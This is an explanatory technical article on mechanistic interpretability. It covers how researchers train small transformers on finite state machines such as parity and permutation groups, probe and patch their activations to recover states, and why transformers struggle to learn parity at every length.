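# Recovering finite state machines from the activations of small transformers

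## Finite state machines and the activations of a transformer

A finite state machine is a device with finitely many states that moves from one to another as it reads or emits symbols. Its only memory is its current state. Many familiar processes fit this description. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists logical reasoning, navigation, games and chemistry among them.

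A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It computes with activations, which are vectors of numbers at each layer and input position, and has no explicit list of states. Researchers train small transformers on sequences from a finite state machine they chose, then look for that machine's states and transitions in the activations. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computation inside a trained network. Its main appeal is that researchers can check their findings against a known correct answer.

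### The machines

The running example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A machine needs to store only one bit to do this, not the string or the count of ones. The bit flips only when the machine reads a 1.

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | reject |
| odd | odd | even | accept |

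This is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, give the standard definition: a finite set Q of states, an alphabet Σ of input symbols, a transition function δ that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if it is in a state from F after reading the last symbol. The parity automaton accepts 0111, which takes it through the states even, odd, even and odd. The strings that a DFA accepts form its language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings.

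Applying δ symbol by symbol defines the generalised transition function δ*, which maps a start state and a whole string to the state reached after reading the string. For the empty string ε, δ*(q, ε) = q. For a symbol σ followed by a string s, δ*(q, σs) = δ*(δ(q, σ), s). Each function determines the other, but computing δ* is a different task from computing δ, and the difference matters a good deal for transformers.

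Some experiments do not need accepting states and use a semiautomaton, which consists only of Q, Σ and δ. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define simulating a semiautomaton as the task of outputting the state after every input, given a start state and a sequence of inputs. As a semiautomaton, parity has one bit of state and two inputs, "toggle" and "do nothing".

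A Moore machine attaches an output label, from any finite set, to each state. A DFA is the special case with the two labels "accept" and "reject". Two states may share a label, in which case the current output does not determine which of them the machine is in.

In all of these, the current state and the input determine the next state. A hidden Markov model instead has random transitions, and it emits symbols rather than reading them. It is defined by a transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and an emission matrix E, whose entry E_iv is the probability that state i emits symbol v. An observer sees only the symbols, so can at best infer a belief state, the probability distribution over machine states given the symbols so far. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses models with four equally likely starting states and six symbols.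 In the easy version, the four states emit the first of the six symbols with probabilities 0.78, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.10. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees that symbol at the start should raise the probability of the first state from 0.25 to 0.83. In the hard version, the emission probabilities are 0.24, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.18, and the same observation raises it only to 0.35.

### When two histories count as the same state

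A state summarizes the input so far, and a good summary keeps only what can still affect the result. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications* (Malkin, 2024), a university course handout, defines this precisely for DFAs. A distinguishing extension of two input histories x and y is a string z for which exactly one of xz and yz belongs to the language. If no such z exists, x and y are equivalent.

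For parity, the histories 1 and 00111 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of ones, so their parities still match after any shared continuation. The histories 1 and 11 are not equivalent, since the empty continuation already separates them. Other histories differ only after more symbols are appended. For example, a DFA for the language of strings whose third-to-last symbol is 1 rejects both 010 and 000, but if a 0 is appended to each, it accepts 0100 and rejects 0000. For any two of the eight strings of length three, some continuation separates them, so the smallest DFA for this language has eight states, although it outputs only yes or no.

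By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when its histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest DFA. A DFA must send distinguishable histories to different states, because two histories that lead to the same state also end in the same state after any continuation. One state per class is enough, with the symbol a leading from the class of x to the class of xa. This rule is consistent because equivalent histories remain equivalent after the same symbol. As Har-Peled (2020) states in lecture slides, the smallest automaton is also unique up to the names of its states. The same reasoning applies to a Moore machine if one compares the output labels after every continuation.

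A machine that counts ones modulo 4 has states 0, 1, 2 and 3. If it accepts in states 1 and 3, it accepts the same strings as the two-state parity machine, and no test on outputs can tell the two apart. Outputs therefore determine the smallest machine, but not whether a network that gives the right answers internally distinguishes two situations or four.

### What a small transformer computes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture in a form that suits this work. The input is a row of tokens, here single symbols, each at its own position. An embedding turns each token into a vector, and that vector starts the residual stream at its position: a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts:

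- An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head assigns weights to the positions, mixes information from their residual streams according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the position that is receiving it.
- An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) then transforms the vector at each position separately, without looking at the others.

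After the last layer, an output layer called the unembedding converts the residual stream into a score for each possible output. In a model that predicts the next symbol, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The networks studied here are tiny compared with GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Adriaensen and Maene use one layer, four heads and a residual stream of 16 numbers, and X uses two layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

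A recurrent neural network, the older architecture for sequences, is a more obvious place to look for a finite state machine than a transformer. It updates a vector h at every step with the same function, h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t), where u_t is the current input. The vector h can serve as the machine's state and g as its transition function δ. Researchers used methods for extracting automata on recurrent networks before trying them on transformers.

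A transformer does not pass a state vector from step to step. Information from an early symbol reaches a later position only through attention, and each such move also takes it up a layer. In X's two-layer networks, which read sequences of 40 symbols, information can pass through attention at most twice before the output, so the networks cannot carry out 40 transitions one after another. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the forward pass, from the input sequence to the activations just before the output layer, is better understood as simulating the generalised transition function, which maps the whole sequence to the final state. Liu and colleagues show that one layer can be enough for parity, with attention combining the ones from all positions at once and the MLP reducing the result modulo 2.

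So the activations at neighbouring positions may correspond to "even" and then "odd" although the network never computed the second state from the first. A researcher can still tabulate which state tends to follow which, but the table describes a series of computed states, and the network need not contain any component that carries out a single transition.

### Superposition, probes and interventions

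If the two parity states are somewhere in the residual stream, they may not be encoded by a single neuron, one coordinate of the vector, that is high for "odd" and low for "even". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning mostly zero, it stored more features than it had dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature has a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions are not at right angles.

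Features interfere with each other when a network stores more of them than it has dimensions. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A later nonlinear step can filter out small errors like these, and they are rarer when few features are active together. Machine states are about as sparse as features can be, since exactly one holds at any time. A network could therefore plausibly pack many states into few dimensions, where inspecting neurons one at a time would miss them.

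Researchers can instead look for directions in the activations by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a known quantity from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the learned parameters, and ŷ is the prediction. To probe for parity, a researcher would collect the activations at the last position of a few thousand strings, label each "even" or "odd", fit W and b on some of them, and measure accuracy on the rest.

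High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read. That information may be left over from earlier processing, and the rest of the network may not use it. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats a warning that complex probes may infer features that the network does not use. For example, if the activations merely preserve the input symbols, a sufficiently powerful probe can compute parity by counting the ones itself.

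In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation during a forward pass and observes the output. The common form is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations in one run with stored activations from a run on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "interchange intervention" as a synonym. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation was sufficient, in that context, to produce the change.

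For parity, the strings 1010 (even) and 0010 (odd) end in the same symbol. If we copy an activation at the last position from the first run into the second and the answer flips from odd to even, the copied vector carried information about the history that the output depends on. After the final layer, the flip is guaranteed because the output at that position depends only on the copied vector, so a flip there reveals very little about how the network arrived at its answer.

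### What "recovering the machine" can mean

A researcher who reports having recovered a machine from a transformer may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

In one sense of recovery, the machine gives the same outputs as the network. Vafa and colleagues define recovery this way for models that generate sequences. After any valid history, the model must be able to produce exactly the continuations that the true machine allows. In practice, they count a token as possible if the model gives it a probability above a small threshold. A model that perfectly predicts which next tokens are valid has recovered the machine, but one that predicts them almost perfectly can still fail completely to recover it. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. The machine's state is the number of disks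 in each column. A model that ignores the game and gives every column probability 1/7 still proposes a valid move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

Another claim is that the machine's states can be read from the activations. The usual evidence is a probe, and the obvious control is an untrained network. X trained linear probes to read the exact belief state from his transformers. In the easy version, the average error (measured by KL divergence, a distance between probability distributions) was 0.029 for the trained networks and 0.032 for untrained networks of the same design. The belief state was readable, but training contributed little. Recent symbols leave traces even in a network with random weights, and the probe can recover the belief state from them.

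The most demanding claim, which only interventions can test, is that the network uses the states to compute its output. If it does, replacing an activation with one from another history with the same machine state should leave the output unchanged, and replacing it with one from a history with a different state should change the output to match that state.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A network that solves parity by adding up the ones matches the two-state machine's outputs perfectly, and a probe after the MLP would find "even" and "odd" there. But intervening on the sum inside the network would show that the network distinguishes more states than the two-state machine does. X therefore reports the measurements for each claim separately.

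### What the known answer settles

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that a method for identifying a network's algorithm is difficult to validate when nobody knows the true algorithm, as is the case with an ordinary language model. A synthetic machine removes part of this difficulty because the experimenter knows the correct state at every step, which supplies labels for a probe, and the correct transition table, which can be compared with an extracted one. The experimenter can also test interventions against an exact target. If they set a network's activation to one that represents state k, the predicted distribution over symbols should be row k of the emission matrix.

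The experimenter knows which machine generated the data, but training may still find a different algorithm with the same outputs. Gupta and colleagues go further and train networks to match a chosen internal structure. Tracr also makes the internal structure known, by compiling human-readable programs into transformer weights. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings on Tracr's synthetic transformers may not generalise to naturally trained ones. A small transformer trained on a machine's output falls between a Tracr model and a natural language model, because ordinary training produced its weights but its data are far simpler than natural language.

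Knowing the target machine also helps to locate a failure. Adriaensen and Maene note that when an extracted automaton differs from the target, either the transformer did not learn the language or the automaton does not correctly model the transformer. Only the latter is a fault in the extraction method. The distinction matters for parity, for example, because earlier experiments they cite found that transformers fail to learn it from data, even though the architecture can provably express it.

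## Designing the task and checking what the model has learned

Researchers can recover a finite state machine from a network only if the network has learned it. What the network learns depends on which training sequences the researchers generate and what the network has to predict about them.

### Four kinds of data

To generate data from a random walk on a state graph, the researcher connects each state to a few successors and records the states the walk visits. The states then appear directly in the data, and the researcher can choose how many there are to suit the question. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) used such walks in *Codebook Features* to test whether their method could disentangle superposition. However, the current state is always the last item in the input, so the network doesn't need to remember anything earlier.

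For a regular language, the researcher generates strings and labels them with a DFA. The task can require memory of the whole string, and automata theory gives the exact number of states in the smallest machine. However, the strings are difficult to sample well. For example, exactly one of the roughly four billion binary strings of length 32 belongs to (01)*, the language that contains the empty string, 01, 0101 and so on. A network trained on uniformly random strings of that length could answer "reject" every time and almost always be right.

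Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, avoid this by first choosing each string's label with a fair coin toss. For a positive example, they pick a length and sample a path of that length through the DFA to an accepting state. For a negative example, they use a random string half the time, and otherwise a positive string with a few random insertions, replacements or deletions. They discard any negative candidate that belongs to the language. The edited strings matter because random negatives often differ so much from the positives that a superficial rule can separate them. Adriaensen and Maene instead steer a random walk towards whichever successor state it has visited less often. This keeps the walk from spending most of its time in a garbage state, a rejecting state that the machine can never leave.

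In a group-product task, each input symbol is an operation that another operation can undo, and the machine state is the product of all operations so far. The group S₅, for example, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Each symbol rearranges them again, and the state is the current arrangement. Because every operation can be undone, changing any single symbol changes the final state. Parity is the smallest nontrivial case. Researchers can make the task harder in algebraically precise steps by changing the group. Among the 19 semiautomata that Liu and colleagues tried, the more complex groups needed deeper networks.

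Hidden Markov models are closer to natural text because their states can't be observed directly. The correct answer at each step is therefore a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and the researcher has to compare activations with that distribution instead of a single state. Noisy emissions make the comparison harder.

### What the network has to predict

Different training tasks can label the same strings differently. Adriaensen and Maene observe that the common tasks all attach a label to each state of the automaton, which makes each task a Moore machine. The language (01)* shows how the tasks differ. Its smallest DFA has a start state A, a state B that it enters from A after reading a 0, and a garbage state G.

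| State | Next after 0 | Next after 1 | State label | Membership label | Permitted next: 0, 1, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | G | A | accept | yes, no, yes |
| B | G | A | B | reject | no, yes, no |
| G (garbage) | G | G | G | reject | no, no, no |

A next symbol is permitted if the string can still be completed to an accepted one after it, and the end marker is permitted if the string so far is in the language. For (01)*, these labels distinguish all three states, just as the state labels do. Membership labels don't distinguish B from G. The machine is in B after the input 0 and in G after the input 1, and the correct answer is "reject" in both cases. The answers differ only if the next symbol is 1, because 01 is in the language and 11 is not. A network trained on membership must therefore distinguish B from G to get later answers right, although no single label reveals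 which of the two states the machine is in.

Permitted next symbols do not always give more information about the state than membership does. For parity, any binary string can be extended to one with an odd number of ones, so 0 and 1 are always permitted and only the end marker varies. The same is true of the language of strings whose third-to-last symbol is 1. Its minimal automaton has eight states, but both tasks give them only two distinct labels.

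Liu and colleagues' transformers reached high accuracy even when the labels only partly revealed the machine's state, which in principle makes learning harder. In one test, the machine counted modulo 4 and the labels showed only whether the count was 0, so three of the four states shared a label. The best model reached 99.9% accuracy. In another, the labels for S₅ gave the position of one of the five objects, and accuracy was 99.6%. Removing labels at random positions hurt the transformers more. As the labels became sparser, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while an LSTM (long short-term memory, a type of recurrent network) was unaffected.

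State labels give the strongest training signal, but they make it less informative to find the states in the final activations later. The output layer has to distinguish every state using those activations, so the training task already requires the states to be there. With membership labels, the network has to learn any separation between B and G without state labels.

Butoi and colleagues give another reason to favour membership. Formal language theory concerns devices that accept or reject strings, so they argue that experiments that test its claims should train networks to do the same. They compared several training objectives on 18 languages. Adding next-symbol prediction as a second task sometimes helped, but no objective was best in every case.

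Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, prefer training a network to predict the set of permitted next symbols at each step over training it to classify whole strings as members or non-members. A constant answer scores 50% on a balanced membership test, but close to zero when a string counts as correct only if the predicted set is right at every step. They also prefer these labels to ordinary language modelling, where the target is simply the symbol that came next and the network has to infer that a symbol is forbidden from never seeing it. For instance, a finite training set of balanced brackets has some greatest nesting depth, so the data are equally consistent with a rule that allows any depth and a rule that allows nothing deeper than that maximum. Training on accepted strings alone can also keep the network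 from learning a garbage state, which a string enters once no continuation can make it acceptable. This failure becomes visible when someone extracts the machine.

### TokFSM, step by step

Tamkin and colleagues built their dataset, TokFSM, to have some of the complexity of language modelling while every state remains known:

1. They create 100 states, numbered 00 to 99.
2. They give each state 10 randomly chosen successors, each with probability 0.1.
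3. They sample random walks through this graph.
4. They write each state as two separate digits, so that the walk 18, 00, 39 becomes the tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. A full sequence has 128 tokens, or 64 states.

The network is a four-layer transformer that receives only digits as input. It has to combine pairs of digits into states, compute which states can follow, and convert the prediction back into digits. Because each state is split across two digits, the embedding of a single token cannot identify it. The split also creates more features to store. The graph allows 686 combinations of a state and the first digit of its successor, while each MLP block outputs only 128 numbers.

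Because the walk is random, even a perfect model has some loss, and the known transition probabilities let us calculate how much. The loss is the average of −ln p over the predicted tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Assume that the first state is equally likely to be any of the 100. The first token has nothing before it, so the model predicts the other 127. The second token completes the first state and could be any of ten digits, which contributes ln 10. Each of the 63 later states is one of ten equally likely successors, so its two digits together also contribute ln 10, however the graph divides the uncertainty between them. The floor is therefore

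(1 + 63) · ln 10 / 127 = 64 ln 10 / 127 ≈ 1.160 nats per token,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The assumption about the first state matters little. If every walk began in the same state, the second token would contribute nothing and the floor would be 63 ln 10 / 127, about 1.142.

The ordinary model reached a loss of 1.179, compared with 2.303 for guessing every digit at random. Its next-token accuracy was 46.36%, but even a model that knows the graph perfectly can't predict every digit. A state's ten successors begin with 6.86 different digits on average, so such a model will guess the second digit correctly only about 69% of the time after seeing the first, and it will guess the first correctly even less often.

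The share of legal moves in sequences the model generates is a more informative measure than loss alone. For the ordinary model, 96.77% of transitions followed an edge of the graph, so it had learned nearly all of the transition table. One version of the model with discrete codes had a loss of 1.269, much closer to the floor than to the loss from random guessing, but only 63.65% of its transitions were legal.

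### Why training lengths are not enough

A loss near its minimum possible value shows that the model predicts well on the kind of strings it trained on, but different algorithms can make the same predictions on all of those strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues found an example with (aa)*, the strings of a's with even length. They trained a transformer in which each position has its own learned vector, on strings of up to 500 symbols. It scored 100% on those lengths and 0% on lengths from 502 to 600. The learned position vectors resembled cos(nπ), which is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The network could get the answer from the position, but it had no trained vectors for positions beyond 500. When the researchers supplied cos(nπ) as the position signal instead, the score was 100% on both ranges.

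The standard way to check whether a network has learned the machine is to test it on strings longer than those in training. A finite state machine works the same way at every length, so a network that has learned it should keep giving correct answers. Adriaensen and Maene train on length 32, test on length 100, and report accuracy on the last ten positions and the average length up to which the network makes no mistake. For TokFSM, such a test would reveal little about memory, because the last three digits are enough for every prediction, provided the network knows which digits begin a state.

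A failed length test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the failure may come from how the network represents positions. On strings that mix two kinds of brackets, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the accuracy of transformers with standard absolute position vectors fell from 100% to 63.3% at up to three times the training length. The accuracy of transformers without explicit position vectors fell only to 93.0%. Liu and colleagues controlled for this on parity by shifting the positions at random during training, so that training covered every position in the longer test strings. Accuracy on longer strings improved but stayed imperfect, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the problem.

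Loss is no better a guide on longer strings. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses parity to study perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, as a measure of correctness. Parity suits this purpose because its simple rule requires a model to be confident, but longer strings are hard enough in practice that the model is sometimes confident and wrong. When a machine's correct answer is known, counting errors directly is safer.

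### The dispute over parity

Experiments seemed for a time to disagree about whether transformers can learn parity. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The transformers got 68.7% of test strings right within that range and 0.0% between 51 and 100 symbols, while LSTMs scored 100% on both. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported more than 99% accuracy on strings of 100 symbols for every semiautomaton they tried, including parity.

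The earlier failure on parity does not fit Liu and colleagues' suggestion that partial observation might account for the failures on regular languages. The end marker is permitted exactly when the number of ones so far has the right parity, so Bhattamishra and colleagues' labels gave the state at every step. Other differences between the two studies are more plausible explanations. Bhattamishra and colleagues used at most four layers and vectors of at most 32 numbers, and averaged the five best configurations. Liu and colleagues used up to 16 layers, sampled fresh strings throughout training and reported the best of 20 runs, because training was unstable. The 2020 scoring was also strict, counting a string as correct only if every step was right. A model with 99% accuracy at each step and independent errors would get only about 61% of 50-symbol strings right.

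The two groups agree about strings outside the training distribution. Liu and colleagues' accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings, and also on strings of the same length when the proportion of ones moved away from the one-half used in training. The second result suggests that the network adds up the ones and then looks up whether the sum is odd, which works only for sums that appeared in training. A random string of 100 fair bits has between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, so training would not have covered a string with 80 ones. Accuracy did fall on unusual counts, as this explanation predicts. The 2022 models had learned parity only over a familiar range of counts, rather than the full two-state machine.

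Later work explains why the general rule is so hard to reach. Much of the explanation depends on sensitivity, the number of bits in an input that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity on n bits, this is always n. For majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are ones, it is about 8 on average when n is 101, because most strings are too far from a tie for one flip to change the answer. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that the average sensitivity of any function computed by a fixed one-layer transformer grows no faster than roughly the square root of n. Parity's sensitivity exceeds that bound when n is large enough, so no such transformer can compute parity at every length. The limit does not rule out the one-layer solution that Liu and colleagues describe, because that solution is built for one length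 and its MLP gets wider as that length increases.

The theorem does not give the length at which a particular network must fail, and it concerns a simplified model without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. Still, it makes it unsurprising that Adriaensen and Maene's one-layer transformers, trained on parity at length 32, did no better than chance on the last ten positions of strings of length 100, scoring 45.8%. Two layers are the minimum. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also construct a four-layer transformer that handles every length with ordinary soft attention and position vectors that do not depend on the length of the input.

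Training may not find such weights, even though they exist. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. The loss landscape became steeper with input length for parity but hardly changed for majority. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects this to the counting solution. An MLP that computes parity from a count has to switch its answer with each additional 1, and a function that oscillates this rapidly requires larger weights and increases the curvature of the loss.

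In the related problem of k-parity, the answer depends on k bits at unknown positions, which the learner has to find. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that no gradient-based method with finite precision can solve this problem in polynomial time when the inputs are uniformly random. It also shows that a one-layer transformer can solve it when a suitable imbalance in the inputs reveals the relevant bits. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers often fail to learn k-parity features when the data also contain an easier pattern. These results do not explain the failures of 2020, because whole-string parity has no hidden positions to find, but they show that the input distribution can determine whether a network learns the intended rule.

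The difficulty largely disappears when the network can output intermediate results. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve parity this way, and Liu and colleagues' transformers kept perfect accuracy on longer strings once they output intermediate states and gave more weight to recent positions. But this changes the experiment for a researcher who wants to recover hidden states, because the states now appear in the output.

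### Errors at familiar lengths

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests whether transformers can remember a single bit, a task that, unlike parity, needs no counting. A flip-flop string alternates instructions and bits, as in "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0". The instruction w writes the following bit to memory, i means that the following bit should be ignored, and r reads the memory, so the bit after it must equal the one most recently written. A two-layer transformer can represent the solution, since it only has to find the latest w and copy the bit that follows.

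The training strings had 512 symbols, with 80% ignore instructions and 10% each of writes and reads. The test strings had the same length but different proportions. The sparse set had 98% ignore instructions and 1% each of writes and reads, so the network often has to look much further back. Well into a string, the chance that the latest write lies more than 50 instructions back is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, in training, and 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%, in the sparse test.

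The transformers appeared perfect on new strings from the training distribution, but they made scattered errors on the sparse set and also on a dense set with only 10% ignore instructions. The error rate varied between random seeds and even between checkpoints of one training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs. Larger networks and more data of the same kind helped the transformers somewhat. Training on a mixture that included the rare cases helped by far the most, but even then only 6 of 25 runs showed no errors.

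These results are from 2023 and cover models of modest size at most, but they affect how one should check any model before looking for a machine in it. Testing on longer strings would have been incomplete here, because the failures already occur at the training length. A researcher also needs to vary how often each symbol appears and how long the machine must hold a state, and to count individual errors where an average would hide them.

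The flip-flop networks also show that the search may find a mechanism that is complicated or wrong. In a simpler version of the task, Liu and colleagues found that networks trained in the usual way had complicated and redundant attention patterns. Training that rewarded sharply focused attention produced a head that matched the ideal pattern, attending only to the latest write. But some sharply focused networks put all their attention on the wrong write.

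## How a transformer computes a state without stepping through the sequence

Accuracy tests show whether a network computes the right state, but not how. The algorithm determines what the activations contain at each layer, so it matters for finding the states. A transformer with fewer layers than input symbols can't combine the transitions one after another and has to combine them some other way.

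### Combining transitions before the state is known

Each input symbol σ defines a function δ(·, σ) that maps every state to its successor. For parity, the symbol 0 maps each state to itself and the symbol 1 swaps the two states. Applying two such functions in a row gives another function, so 1 followed by 1 has the same effect as 0. Composition is associative, meaning the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. A network can therefore combine the functions for the fifth and sixth symbols without knowing the machine's state after the fourth.

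Three objects start in the order ABC. Each input symbol rearranges them, so the machine has six states, one for each possible order. The table below labels each rearrangement with the order it produces from ABC, so BAC means "swap whatever is in the first two places" and CAB means "move the last object to the front". Three rounds of pairing are enough to combine eight symbols.

| Stage | Rearrangements, from first to last |
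|---|---|
| Input: eight symbols | BAC, ACB, CAB, BAC, CBA, CAB, ACB, BCA |
| Round 1: products of two symbols | BCA, ACB, ACB, CBA |
| Round 2: products of four symbols | BAC, BCA |
| Round 3: product of all eight | ACB |

In the first pair, the first symbol turns ABC into BAC, and the second swaps the last two objects, giving BCA. Applying all eight symbols one at a time takes the machine through the states BAC, BCA, ABC, BAC, CAB, BCA, BAC and ACB. This reaches the same final state, but in eight steps instead of three.

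The middle rows contain products of segments, which are generally not machine states. After round 2, the entry BCA describes what symbols 5 to 8 do to any starting order. The machine's state after the eighth symbol is ACB, which also depends on the first four symbols. A product that begins with the first symbol is also a machine state, because the machine always starts from ABC. For example, the product of the first four symbols, BAC, is the state after the fourth.

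A network that has to give the state at every position needs a calculation like this for each one. After l rounds, position t holds the product of the last 2ˡ symbols, or of all the symbols so far if there are fewer. In the next round, it fetches the product stored 2ˡ positions earlier and places it before its own. In the example, position 6 holds the product of symbols 3 to 6 after two rounds. Those four symbols cancel, so the product is "do nothing", while the machine's state is BCA. A probe for the machine state would fail there, although the network would reach the right answer in one more round.

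### How many layers a state requires

Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do this kind of calculation for every semiautomaton. Attention fetches the earlier product, and the MLP composes the two functions. The number of layers grows in proportion to log T, where T is the length of the string. Seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols, since 2⁷ = 128. The residual stream needs a dimension proportional to the number of states |Q|, and the MLP needs a width proportional to |Q|².

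"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the string. A shortcut is interesting only if its width is also moderate, because a sufficiently wide network of constant depth could memorise the answer to every string. For binary strings of length 100, it would have to memorise 2¹⁰⁰ answers.

Some machines need only a fixed number of layers, however long the string is. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) sketches such a method for the three objects. Any rearrangement of them consists of some number of rotations, each of which moves the last object to the front, followed by at most one swap of the first two objects. A swap reverses the direction of all later rotations. The network can therefore first work out, for each position, whether the number of earlier swaps is odd. It then adds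 up the rotations modulo 3, counting a rotation as negative if an odd number of swaps came before it. For the eight symbols above, the rotations add up to 1 modulo 3, and the five swaps reduce to one because five is odd. One rotation turns ABC into CAB, and one swap turns that into ACB. This matches the answer in the table, but the network would hold two counts instead of products of segments.

The Krohn-Rhodes theorem, a result from algebra, generalises this decomposition. It factors a semiautomaton into simple components, much as an integer factors into primes. If the semiautomaton is solvable, a technical condition, it needs only modular counters and memory units that an input can overwrite. These components form a cascade, in which each can use the states of those before it. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can simulate either kind of component. The depth of the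 network then depends on the number of states and not on T.

Keeping the depth fixed requires a wider network. In this construction, the dimension of the residual stream can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the MLP grows in proportion to the sequence length T because it must store the remainder for every possible count. The theorem guarantees that a factorisation exists but does not give a way to find it. Even so, gradient descent found accurate solutions for all 19 semiautomata tested.

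The smallest semiautomaton that isn't solvable has 60 states, and its transitions generate A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects (those produced by an even number of swaps). For semiautomata that aren't solvable, Liu and colleagues prove that constant depth with moderate width is impossible unless the circuit classes TC⁰ (constant depth) and NC¹ (logarithmic depth) are the same. Researchers generally expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

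Other machines can be simulated with even fewer layers than the general theory guarantees. One tracks a walker on a line of n squares who moves left or right and stays put when blocked by an end. Two layers are enough for any n, because the network only has to find the walker's latest contact with an end and add up the moves since then. In a trained network, Liu and colleagues found some attention heads that computed uniform sums and others that detected each end, as this construction requires. They could interpret only a few simple networks, and they did not claim that their networks follow the constructions in general.

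Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, are more pessimistic about tracking states without recurrence. If a network computes each state from the previous one, every new state must lie deeper in the network than the last, and the network eventually runs out of layers. They acknowledge that some sequences of updates can be merged into one step, and cite a proof that about log n layers are necessary and sufficient to recognise regular languages on strings of length n. The lower bound must apply only to harder regular languages, since a fixed number of layers is enough for parity. They also caution that the proof establishes which networks can be constructed, but not whether training will find them.

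The networks of Liu and colleagues did poorly on strings longer than those in training, possibly in part because longer strings produced counts the networks had not seen. A scan is limited instead by its number of rounds, since seven rounds of doubling cover at most 128 symbols.

### Two mechanisms in trained networks

Li and colleagues tested which algorithm networks learn in practice. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects (the group S₃) and another million for five objects (S₅). They trained the networks on 90% of the sequences to output the state after every permutation. Most experiments started with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters already trained on ordinary text. Others started with GPT-2 models or random weights.

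They first worked out what results each algorithm would produce under probing and intervention. The associative scan is the repeated doubling described above. The parity-assisted scan first determines whether the state is an even or odd permutation, then uses a scan to choose among the states of that parity.

| Algorithm | States that a probe can read | Parity of the state | Prefix that must be restored to repair the answer |
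|---|---|---|---|
| One transition per layer | one more position per layer | readable only once the state is, if at all | one symbol longer per layer |
| Fixed depth | all positions after a few layers | readable after a few layers | no prefix works after those layers |
| Associative scan | twice as many positions per layer | readable only once the state is, if at all | twice as long per layer |
| Parity-assisted scan | twice as many positions per layer | readable after a few layers | doubles, but a wrong parity persists after the early layers |

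The last column refers to prefix patching, a form of activation patching. Li and colleagues change the first symbol of a clean sequence to get a corrupted one, then patch the clean activations at the first few positions of one layer into the corrupted run. With LD as the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, the repair score is

(LD after patching − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

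which is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

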